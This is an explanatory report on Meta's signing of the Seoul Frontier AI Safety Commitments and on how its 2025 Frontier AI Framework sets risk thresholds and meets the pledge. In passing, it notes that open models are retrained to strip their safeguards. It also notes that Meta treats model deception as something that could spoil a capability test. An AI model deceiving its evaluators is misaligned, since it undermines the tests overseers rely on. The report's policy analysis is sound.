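# Meta's Signature on the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

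## What did Meta promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to assess the severe risks of their most capable models and to keep those risks below limits that each company sets in advance. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama family of AI models, was one of the sixteen companies that signed. It had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and released its Frontier AI Framework a week before that summit. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy found it refreshing that Meta acknowledged that certain models may be too dangerous to release. It also noted that Meta had not published the framework entirely at its own discretion, because it had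 already promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for intolerable risk.

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May, six months after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first signatories as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined in February 2025, just before the French summit: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

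A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it does when those risks are too high. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such policies usually consist of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the developer takes measures specified in advance. For example, under its framework at the time, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would deploy a model only if the model rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, quotes these rules and their equivalents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

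### The text of the pledge

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with the companies' promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate that they have done so by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. Publishing the framework met the deadline, but Meta still had to do what the rest of the text requires.

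The companies also say they will follow a list of current best practices. These include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), sharing information, protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. Little of this was new to Meta, which had signed a similar set of pledges at the White House in July 2023. Meta (2023) quoted parts of those pledges in a policy statement for the UK government, and the quoted passages on information sharing and protecting weights match the Seoul list almost word for word. Most of what Seoul added is in the eight numbered commitments, which the drafters grouped under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

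Under commitment I, a company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.

Under Commitment II, the core of the pledge, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", checks whether a model has crossed them, and monitors how close it is to doing so. The thresholds should draw on input from trusted actors, including the company's home government where appropriate, and should be consistent with any international agreements that government has joined. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose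 intolerable risk.

The signatories could base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or something else. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a capability threshold as a limit on what a model is able to do, and a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to do a certain amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they advise companies to use them mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. They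 add that nobody knew whether the capability thresholds then in use kept risk at an acceptable level. The duty to give reasons is therefore important, because readers can't tell from a capability threshold alone how much danger the company has decided to accept.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define their own thresholds before the meeting in France, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

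In Commitment III, the company promises to explain how it will identify and apply safeguards that keep risk within its thresholds, including changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.

Under commitment IV, the company sets out what it will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. It may develop and deploy the model further only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and the UK government put it at the top of its announcement. It covers development as well as release, so a company that finds a model too dangerous to release cannot keep training it in private. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models exceed them, so a company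 that sets them high enough may never have to stop anything.

In Commitments V and VI, Meta promised to keep investing in its ability to carry out the earlier commitments, to monitor whether its safeguards are still adequate, and to add new ones when they are not. It also promised to assign people, responsibilities and enough resources to this work.

Commitment VII requires public transparency about how the company implements I to VI. Publishing a policy is not enough, because an outsider should be able to learn whether the company ran the assessments on a given model and how well the safeguards worked. The company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, which for Meta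 is the United States. The company itself weighs its commercial interest against the benefit to society, and no outside party has a right to see how it does so.

Under Commitment VIII, the company agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so.

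### How binding is it?

The pledge is voluntary by its own terms, with no body assigned to check compliance and no penalty for failure. In July 2025, the British government was asked in a parliamentary question how it was getting signatories to honour their promises. The technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* that the government expected them to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, but she mentioned no means of enforcement.

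There was already some reason for doubt in May 2024. During the Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given it access. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit*, asked the responsible ministry about this and about when it would push for mandatory rules. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, called the pledge "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it, especially the promise to halt dangerous models, but said regulation would have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies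 were doing enough. That is probably the most realistic account of how the Commitments could work, since they give critics a text to hold a company to and the penalty for breaking them is embarrassment.

The wording is also soft in places. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. The companies "will" set thresholds, but the reasons, examples and outside input "should" accompany them. The companies may also change their approaches to the three outcomes as the science evolves, so a signatory can rewrite its framework without breaking its word, provided that it announces the change publicly and gives its reasons.

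Two definitions at the end of the text affect how much the pledge requires. The first adds a real constraint, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A limit too vague to test would fail that requirement, although the drafters did not specify whether outsiders must be able to run the test or only the company. The second narrows the whole pledge. The Commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues observe that an earlier version said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the standard rises whenever anyone builds a better model. Read literally, the definition means that a company whose best model trails the leaders by some months has no frontier AI and no obligations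 for that model, however dangerous it would have seemed a year before.

### Where Meta stood when it signed

Meta had further to go than its closest rivals. By METR's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only three signatories that had published detailed policies by then. A few days before the summit, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, wrote that "Meta has nothing like an RSP" (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy). Meta had begun testing whether Llama 3, its newest model, could help with weapons of mass destruction or had certain cyberattack skills, but it had not promised any particular response to bad results. The rivals' policies were uneven too. Stein-Perlman mainly criticized DeepMind's, which often uses the word "aim" but never "commit".

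Meta had passed up an earlier chance to set thresholds. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked six companies for their safety policies, including one on "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what became safety frameworks. In that section Meta described its past safety work and its White House pledges but gave no thresholds. Elsewhere it conceded that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but did not say which ones were not. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six companies' policies against 42 government-recommended practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Meta came last with 48%, against 82% for Anthropic, and lost most of its points on securing weights and preventing misuse. The review was quick and covered only what the companies had written,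 so it is weak evidence of what they did in practice.

Meta's position on paper had not improved by December 2024, seven months after Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Meta an F for safety frameworks and an F overall, with the lowest total score of six companies. The deadline was still two months away, and the index's expert panel graded strictly. Zhipu AI and xAI also got an F for frameworks, and the highest grade in that category was Anthropic's D+.

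A month before the summit, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta would not open source a model if its capabilities changed in kind and the company felt it was "not responsible to open source it". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what sort of change that would be. Zuckerberg found the question hard to answer in the abstract, because a model can be good or bad in too many ways to list up front. He preferred to ask of each new model which harms Meta would be unable to mitigate. This is a defensible way to run a release process, but it is close to the opposite of commitment II, under which a company names its limits in advance and illustrates them with examples.

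When it signed, Meta did not indicate how it would close that gap. The UK government's announcement includes a statement by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. He said that safety and innovation should go together, mentioned Llama 3 and some new open-source safety tools, and argued that "democratizing access to this technology" was essential. He also looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". He did not mention thresholds, a safety framework or halting a model. OpenAI's representative, by comparison, pointed to the framework that OpenAI already had.

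### Why open release makes the promise harder to keep

Meta also differed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by publishing the weights of its Llama models for others to download, run and modify. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. The other three companies ran their leading models on their own servers. The Commitments allow companies to publish weights. Their security clauses protect only unreleased weights, and nobody in Seoul asked Meta to stop publishing them.

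Commitments IV and V are the difficult ones for Meta because they assume that a company can keep managing risk after deployment. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The UK government said in its 2023 guidance, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote, that access through a company's own interface preserves "the ability to update or roll back a model after deployment". Once the weights are public, Meta can release a better-protected version, but it cannot update or withdraw the copies that people already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

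People do remove these safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites analyses that found numerous open models retrained to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. Patel had raised the same problem with Zuckerberg, who agreed that people acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff" and that this was an issue. One remedy he suggested was keeping certain knowledge out of the training data. The update has since reported evidence that such filtering prevents misuse more robustly, though it still rates the protective techniques for open models as immature.

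Meta therefore has to rely almost entirely on its assessment before release. It has to estimate the residual risk of the model as a determined outsider might modify it, perhaps years later and with better tools. If Meta gets this estimate wrong, it can't correct the mistake after release, as a company with a closed model could.

None of this settles whether open release is a bad idea. Zuckerberg argued that a world in which one institution has far stronger AI than everybody else may be as dangerous as one in which AI is widespread, and that defenders with good open models can hold off attackers with weaker ones. When asked whether that logic extends to biological weapons, he did not claim to know. The US government leaned the same way that summer. The *FACT SHEET* (2024) from the NTIA, the federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended monitoring open models for risks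 without mandating restrictions on them, because they let small companies, researchers and non-profits build on earlier work. But a signatory of the Commitments has to weigh such benefits within limits it has already published, and Meta had not published any as of May 2024.

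## What did Meta's framework of February 2025 say it would do?

Meta published its limits in the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) on 3 February 2025. It names six catastrophic outcomes involving hacking, fraud, or chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would make one of these outcomes possible, unless it can reduce the risk. It will also hold back a model that gives an attacker significant help, but not enough to make the outcome possible. It may release other models, and says it intends to keep releasing models openly.

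Meta's newsroom post of the same day, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), links the framework to the promise made in Seoul. It argues at more length for open source, which it calls "not optional" if America is to keep its lead in technology and security. Its text covers threat modelling, thresholds and mitigations, but does not mention that Meta might stop developing a model.

The quotations here come from the copy of the framework in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. AGORA labels its copy "Version 1.1", but the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the document in April 2026, lists only an "initial version" for 3 February 2025. The core passage on thresholds in AGORA's copy matches, word for word, what METR copied from Meta's own PDF in March 2025.

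### From outcomes to tests

Most companies set their thresholds by asking what a model can do. Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent and works backwards, on the grounds that capabilities change quickly and can serve good or bad ends, whereas the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. A risk has to meet four criteria to get onto Meta's list:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
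- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill, using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent them.

Three of the six listed outcomes involve cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in to a company-sized network that follows best security practice, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale scams. The other three are the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people, and the development of high-impact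 biological weapons with novel capabilities.

All six involve people misusing a model. The Center for AI Policy found it strange that Meta left out the risks from AI agents acting on their own, when experts expected agents to be a major trend of 2025. Meta mentions deception by models and automated AI research, but only as things that could spoil a test or make a model more capable than it looks.

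For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios and gives examples of the "enabling capabilities", or skills, a model would need for each. In the scenario for the automated break-in, a model carries out the entire attack, from entering the network to stealing a company's most valuable data, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. The example capability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in hacking a practice system) as reliably as a professional. Meta withholds the detailed steps and the full list of capabilities while it works out how to balance transparency against security. Withholding them is sensible for weapons, but outsiders can't check whether Meta is testing for the right skills.

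Before training a model, staff pick a "reference class" of comparable models, their own and other companies', and use it to predict what the new model will be able to do. If they expect the new model to go well beyond the current frontier, they first hold a threat modelling exercise. They then test an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Meta calls this an "absence validation test" because it is meant to confirm that the enabling capabilities are missing. If they are missing, training continues. If the model has all of them to a sufficient degree, Meta goes on to test whether it would enable the scenario itself.

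Testers are supposed to give the model the tools and supporting software that a real attacker might use, and to consider how Meta plans to release it. Meta then applies safeguards, such as further training, filters against misuse or a staged release, and assesses the risk that remains. A leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

METR compared the twelve safety policies that companies had published by March 2025. It counted Meta's among the seven that include conditions for halting development, but not among the nine that say when or how often the company will test its models. Meta writes only that it "typically" repeats its evaluations as a model nears the end of training.

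### The three risk levels

| Level | Which models reach it | What Meta will do | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Only a small number of experts have access; protection against hacking and theft as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
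| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any | Keep the model unreleased and add safeguards until the risk is moderate | Only a core research team has access; protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results | Depends on the type of release |

Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task beyond what they could do with the resources they already have. In an uplift study, one group works with the new model and a control group works without it. Meta's glossary lists textbooks, the internet and existing AI models among the resources the control group can use. To "uniquely enable" a scenario, a model must be "an essential controlling factor". For the critical level, this means the scenario would not occur without this particular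 model.

None of these levels is defined by a number. Meta concedes in two footnotes that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to provide definitive metrics for uplift or for how well a model must perform to count as having the enabling capabilities. Experts deliberate on both questions through Meta's internal governance process, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

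Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find this problem across the industry. They warn that undefined words like "significant" allow a threshold to drift as models improve, and that a yes-or-no cut-off hides how likely the harm is. They do credit Meta with one concrete benchmark, a scenario involving software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. But that figure describes the harm and doesn't measure how close a model has come to causing it.

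For models below the critical level, Meta also weighs the benefits. It gives no formula, saying that benefits and risks emerge gradually and that people must judge how much a gain matters even when it is measured in dollars. It isn't clear whether benefits could justify releasing a high-risk model. The table rules out such a release, but Meta also says it will consider benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below critical, which includes those rated high. On the stricter reading, benefits can influence the choice of safeguards but can't justify releasing a model that is still rated high.

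### A worked example

Suppose Meta is training a model that solves most of the simple hacking exercises it is given but few of the hard ones. With the usual attack tools, it can map a practice network and break into the first machine, but it never reaches the data it is meant to steal. Meta plans to publish the model's weights.

This model is not critical, so training continues. The break-in scenario requires a complete automated attack, and the model can't finish one. It also lacks the enabling capability given as an example, which is professional-level skill at complex exercises. There is no pass mark for that skill, so staff have to decide how many hard exercises the model would have needed to complete.

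Whether a model is rated high or moderate risk depends on how much uplift it provides. If testers using the model completed an average of 9 of the 20 stages of a practice attack, and a control group completed 7, the framework would allow a panel of experts to reach either rating. The panel could call the two extra stages significant, and Meta would then keep the model unreleased until safeguards reduced the risk, or it could call the difference modest and clear the model for release.

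Meta might also never run the uplift study. It says a deeper assessment "may include" one, and staff decide where to look more closely by comparing the model with its reference class. If similar models are already on the market and this one did no better in early tests, it will probably get a moderate rating without one.

If the panel chooses high, what happens next should depend heavily on how Meta plans to release the model. Training the model to refuse hacking requests should count for little if the weights are published, because outsiders can remove that training. Meta's rule that tests must reflect the intended release supports this view, but Meta's own people again judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The research or product team reviews the assessment, other specialists join "as needed", and a leadership team whose members Meta does not identify makes the decision.

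### What if another model is just as dangerous?

The Center for AI Policy asked how to read "uniquely" if another model, or a small group of human experts, could enable the same scenario. Meta's glossary largely settles the question. If a rival's model could enable the scenario, it could occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model is not critical. Read literally, this would let two companies that finished equally dangerous models in the same week each cite the other's model as the reason its own was not critical.

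Such a model doesn't fit the high level either, which Meta reserves for models that don't enable any scenario. That leaves moderate, the level at which Meta releases models. A moderate model must not give significant uplift, and the measured uplift may well be small if the control group is already using the rival's model.

Meta argues that a model cannot be used to bring about a catastrophe if it does not uniquely enable an essential step towards it, because that step "is still a barrier". This is false when several models can help with the step, because the step is then no longer a barrier even though no single model uniquely enables it. The "net new" criterion has a similar weakness, since an outcome that existing AI tools make possible is no longer new, and Meta says it may remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria.

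There is a serious argument for judging models this way. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up its benefits. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that fixed thresholds could handicap a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. It also says that relative thresholds may lead to "risk creep". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They found provisions related to Meta's at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

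*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a precedent in European transport regulation, which says a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. That comparison only helps if the existing risk is acceptable. Regulators have had a long time to judge this for trains, but they have given no such approval to a rival's latest AI model. Jackson and colleagues similarly object to comparing new models with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI.

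The defence is weakest when Meta publishes a model's weights, as it usually does. If a rival kept its model on its own servers and Meta published the weights of an equally capable one, attackers would gain something the rival had not given them. Meta never explains whether a closed model counts as an existing resource. It dropped "uniquely enable" as its main test in 2026.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must possess all the enabling capabilities before it crosses a threshold, so one that helps with a single important step doesn't count. This is true of the critical level, but a model can reach the high level by significantly improving performance on "key capabilities or tasks", even if it lacks others. Meta would have to look for this uplift in a model that has just passed its absence test, and it hasn't promised to do so every time, even though an attacker can often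 supply the missing skill.

Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. A person chose the goals and directed the work, so the attacks did not match Meta's break-in scenario, which describes complete automation. A framework that concentrates on fully automated attacks can miss a lot of ordinary crime that AI has made easier, unless its assessors treat that help as significant uplift.

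### When would Meta actually stop?

The instruction to stop applies only when Meta can't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", which Meta itself chooses. If a model were too dangerous to publish, Meta could decide to use it only in-house, conclude that the risk was now manageable and keep training. The promise to stop is weaker if Meta can satisfy it by changing its deployment plan. Restricting access is still a real safeguard, because each of the six outcomes requires an attacker with access to the model, and Meta says it will test the safeguards on models it does not plan to release externally. But further training makes the model more valuable to a thief.

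The framework also leaves unclear how narrow a deployment has to be. Its glossary treats using a model in Meta's products as a form of release, which would keep a high-risk model out of WhatsApp. However, its section on evaluation rules out only releasing such a model "externally", and does not say whether a public chatbot counts as external release.

A model that enables a threat scenario may still avoid a permanent stop to its development. Meta pauses development, reduces the risk as far as it can, and investigates whether other barriers stand between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds new scenarios to the framework and retests the model against the revised version. The model's risk level can then drop to high.

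Meta's reason is that a scenario covers only one essential part of a long path. Someone who has learned how to make a weapon may still be unable to get the materials. That is a fair point, and a model moved down to high risk still can't be released until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta asks only whether a barrier exists now. If the barrier disappears two years after Meta has published the weights, nobody can take them back. Meta also describes its scenarios as "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophe, and it can't be confident of that if it expects to find further barriers whenever a model completes a scenario.

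The line between high and critical risk is also unclear. Meta rates a model high if it significantly helps with a threat scenario and critical if it enables the scenario. This works for the network break-in, because testers can see whether the model finished the attack. It works less well for novel biological weapons, where the scenario is that a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" development. A model that gives significant uplift towards that has more or less brought it about, so the same test result could support either rating. Meta would hold the model back in both cases, which limits the damage from a wrong rating, but it would have to stop training only if it rated the model critical.

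The two levels also differ on security, where Meta promises less for the more dangerous models. At the high level, it promises protections against hacking and theft without qualification. At the critical level, it promises them only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Some limit is reasonable, since no company can guarantee that a determined government won't steal its files, and fewer people would have access to a critical model, but the feasibility condition already provides that limit. The commercial condition also lets Meta reject an effective protection because it costs too much, and Meta sets no minimum level of protection that it would provide regardless of cost.

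## Did the framework meet the pledge?

Meta published its framework on time, and the text addresses all eight of the Seoul commitments. It fully meets only two of them, and it falls short most clearly on what outsiders can learn and check. Reviewers often conflate whether the framework meets the commitments with the separate question of whether it is any good. Within three weeks of publication, the Center for AI Policy had commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, had listed Meta among the companies that failed to. Both can be right, because Meta published the document it had promised but left out some of the required content.

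### Did Meta publish on time?

Meta published its framework a week before the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six had published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI from the original sixteen, and 01.AI and MiniMax from the four that joined later. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve.

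Being on the list doesn't mean a company was on time. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had only a draft framework in February 2025 and released the final version in August.

### How does it compare with each commitment?

Meta's framework meets two of the eight commitments and partly meets the other six.

| Commitment | Result | What Meta wrote |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Met | Meta compares a planned model with similar ones, tests an early checkpoint and assesses residual risk before release |
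| II. Set, explain and illustrate thresholds for intolerable risk | Partly met | Three levels and six outcomes with example scenarios, but no "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Partly met | Four examples of safeguards, none tied to a risk level, and unspecified "security protections" |
| IV. Set out what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and halt if safeguards fail | Met | "We will stop development" if Meta can't mitigate a critical risk |
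| V. Keep investing, and monitor whether safeguards still work | Partly met | Meta accepts that it must observe deployed models, but gives no procedure and lists better monitoring of open models as future research |
| VI. Keep to I–V, and assign roles and resources | Partly met | "A leadership team" approves releases, with no named members and no one responsible for each risk |
| VII. Be transparent about how I–VI work in practice | Partly met | Meta plans to share "relevant information", but doesn't promise to publish results against its thresholds |
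| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Partly met | Outside experts join some exercises, but Meta doesn't explain whether anyone outside checks that it follows the framework |

These verdicts involve some judgement. A stricter reader would mark Meta down on Commitment IV, because Meta can avoid a permanent stop by planning a narrower deployment or adding new threat scenarios. A more lenient reader would point out that most of the gaps under Commitment II concern things companies "should" do, such as consulting governments. That defence doesn't apply to the main requirements of Commitments VII and VIII, which are things companies pledged they "will" do.

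### Which models does it cover?

Meta's framework gives two definitions of frontier AI. The section on scope repeats the UK and Republic of Korea governments' published wording, which covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The glossary covers only models that "exceed" them. Under the glossary's definition, a Meta model that only matched the best existing one would fall outside the framework, so Meta would not have to test it, rate its risk or consider withholding it.

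This may well be a drafting slip. The scope section is the one that refers to the Commitments, and Meta warns at the start of the glossary that people disagree on how to define some terms. But the difference matters more for Meta than for most companies, because an open model that equals the best closed one still gives attackers something new. Stelling and colleagues put Meta among the five companies with the most capable models, but a company can belong to that group without having a model better than all the others.

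The scope section also limits the framework to "forthcoming" models. Meta therefore did not have to reassess the Llama models it had already published, although it says it may re-evaluate some models when it revises the framework.

### Can anyone tell when a model crosses a threshold?

Under the Commitments, it should be possible to tell when a model breaches a threshold, but Meta relies on expert judgement instead of numbers. Stelling and colleagues accept that a permanent set of metrics may not be possible, but they think Meta should publish the tests and cut-offs it uses now, with conservative values until better ones exist. They gave Meta 50%, the joint-highest score, for describing its warning signs in words and 0% for putting numbers on them.

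A numerical threshold needs to be tied to a specific harm. Magic, which develops AI models for coding, promised to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Anyone with access to the model could check its score, but Stelling and colleagues found the figure arbitrary because Magic hadn't connected it to any route by which a model could cause harm. Meta, by contrast, describes the harms in some detail, but an outsider can't measure how close a model is to causing them.

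The Commitments don't require numbers, so a decision by Meta's experts arguably counts as an assessment. The assessment would be more convincing if Meta also promised to publish the evidence behind the decision, because other experts could then see whether they agreed.

### Who has a say?

Commitment II calls for input from trusted actors, and Meta reports that "engagements with governments" informed its threat modelling. Meta adds in a footnote, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that assessing some catastrophic risks will require working with officials who have specific knowledge. The company doesn't identify the governments or explain what they contributed.

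Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that Meta had consulted regulators or the public about how much risk is acceptable, which is different from asking officials how an attack might work. They gave Meta 0% for this, and nearly every other company got the same score.

It is just as hard to find out who makes the decisions inside Meta. The company scored 75% for its procedure for deciding on development and release, again the joint highest, but only 10% for identifying who is responsible for each risk and 0% for board oversight. Other companies were more specific. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, lists the job titles of the people on its governance board.

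Meta may have assigned these responsibilities privately. Commitment VI requires companies to assign them but doesn't expressly require publishing the names. But Commitment VII calls for public transparency about all six earlier commitments, and the public can learn very little from the phrase "a leadership team".

### Will the public see the results?

Meta says it plans to "continue sharing relevant information" through research papers and model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model. It doesn't promise to publish a model's risk rating or the test results behind it, or to alert a government if a model reaches the critical level. By the time Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks, OpenAI had promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area and its reasons for deployment with each major release. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government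 if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard.

Meta responds that open models are inherently more transparent because anyone can download them and test what they can do. This is a real advantage, since outsiders can't examine a closed model nearly as thoroughly. But outsiders can start only after Meta has published the weights, when it is too late to withhold the model. They also can't examine the models Meta decides not to release, which are the ones where its promises to hold back matter most.

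Meta published the framework before applying it to a new model, so it couldn't include any results, and Meta's compliance with Commitment VII would have to be judged on later models. Commitment VIII was easier to meet because Meta had only to explain how outsiders take part. In the framework, Meta describes workshops and red-teaming with outside experts, and says that contact with academics, civil society and governments helps it keep the framework up to date. The only thing Meta leaves out is whether anyone outside the company checks that it follows the framework.

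### Does it contain the right parts?

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker comes closest to an outside compliance check. The Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the pledge. It did not specify in its announcement which component Meta had missed. The finding is consistent with the gaps under Commitments VII and VIII but doesn't confirm any particular one.

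The tracker also graded the companies, from a B- for Anthropic to an F for six others. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so Meta's weakness on this point was typical of the industry.

METR checked the twelve published policies for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. In the December 2025 edition of the comparison, Meta's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft. But the comparison records only whether an element is present, so a company gets the same credit for one line on security as for three pages.

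Reviewers can disagree even about whether a framework includes a given element. In its March edition, METR (2025) did not count Meta among the companies that specify when or how often they will test their models. The December edition does, although METR's running list shows no update to Meta's framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for the frequency of its tests, because Meta sets neither a time interval nor an amount of computing power after which it will test again.

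### Is it a good framework?

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it describes an exemplary version. Phrases such as "we may consider" earn less than a firm promise. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

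Meta scored 21% overall, against a median of 18%. It came fourth, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which the study discloses. The overall score is the average of four areas:

| Area | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
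| Treating risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Meta did best at risk modelling. Its score of 41% was the highest of the twelve because it publishes threat scenarios for each of six catastrophic outcomes. It would have scored higher if it had set out the individual steps that lead to harm and had outside experts review the finished risk models. It also scored highest for defining how much risk it will tolerate, though with only 22%. The reviewers treated the six outcomes as an implicit limit, but Meta doesn't state what probability of each outcome it would accept.

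Meta did worse at explaining how it would control the risks. For example, it got 75% for specifying who may have access to high-risk and critical models, but 10% for describing the security measures that would prevent anyone else from gaining access. Amazon, which describes such measures over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards, got 74% for its description.

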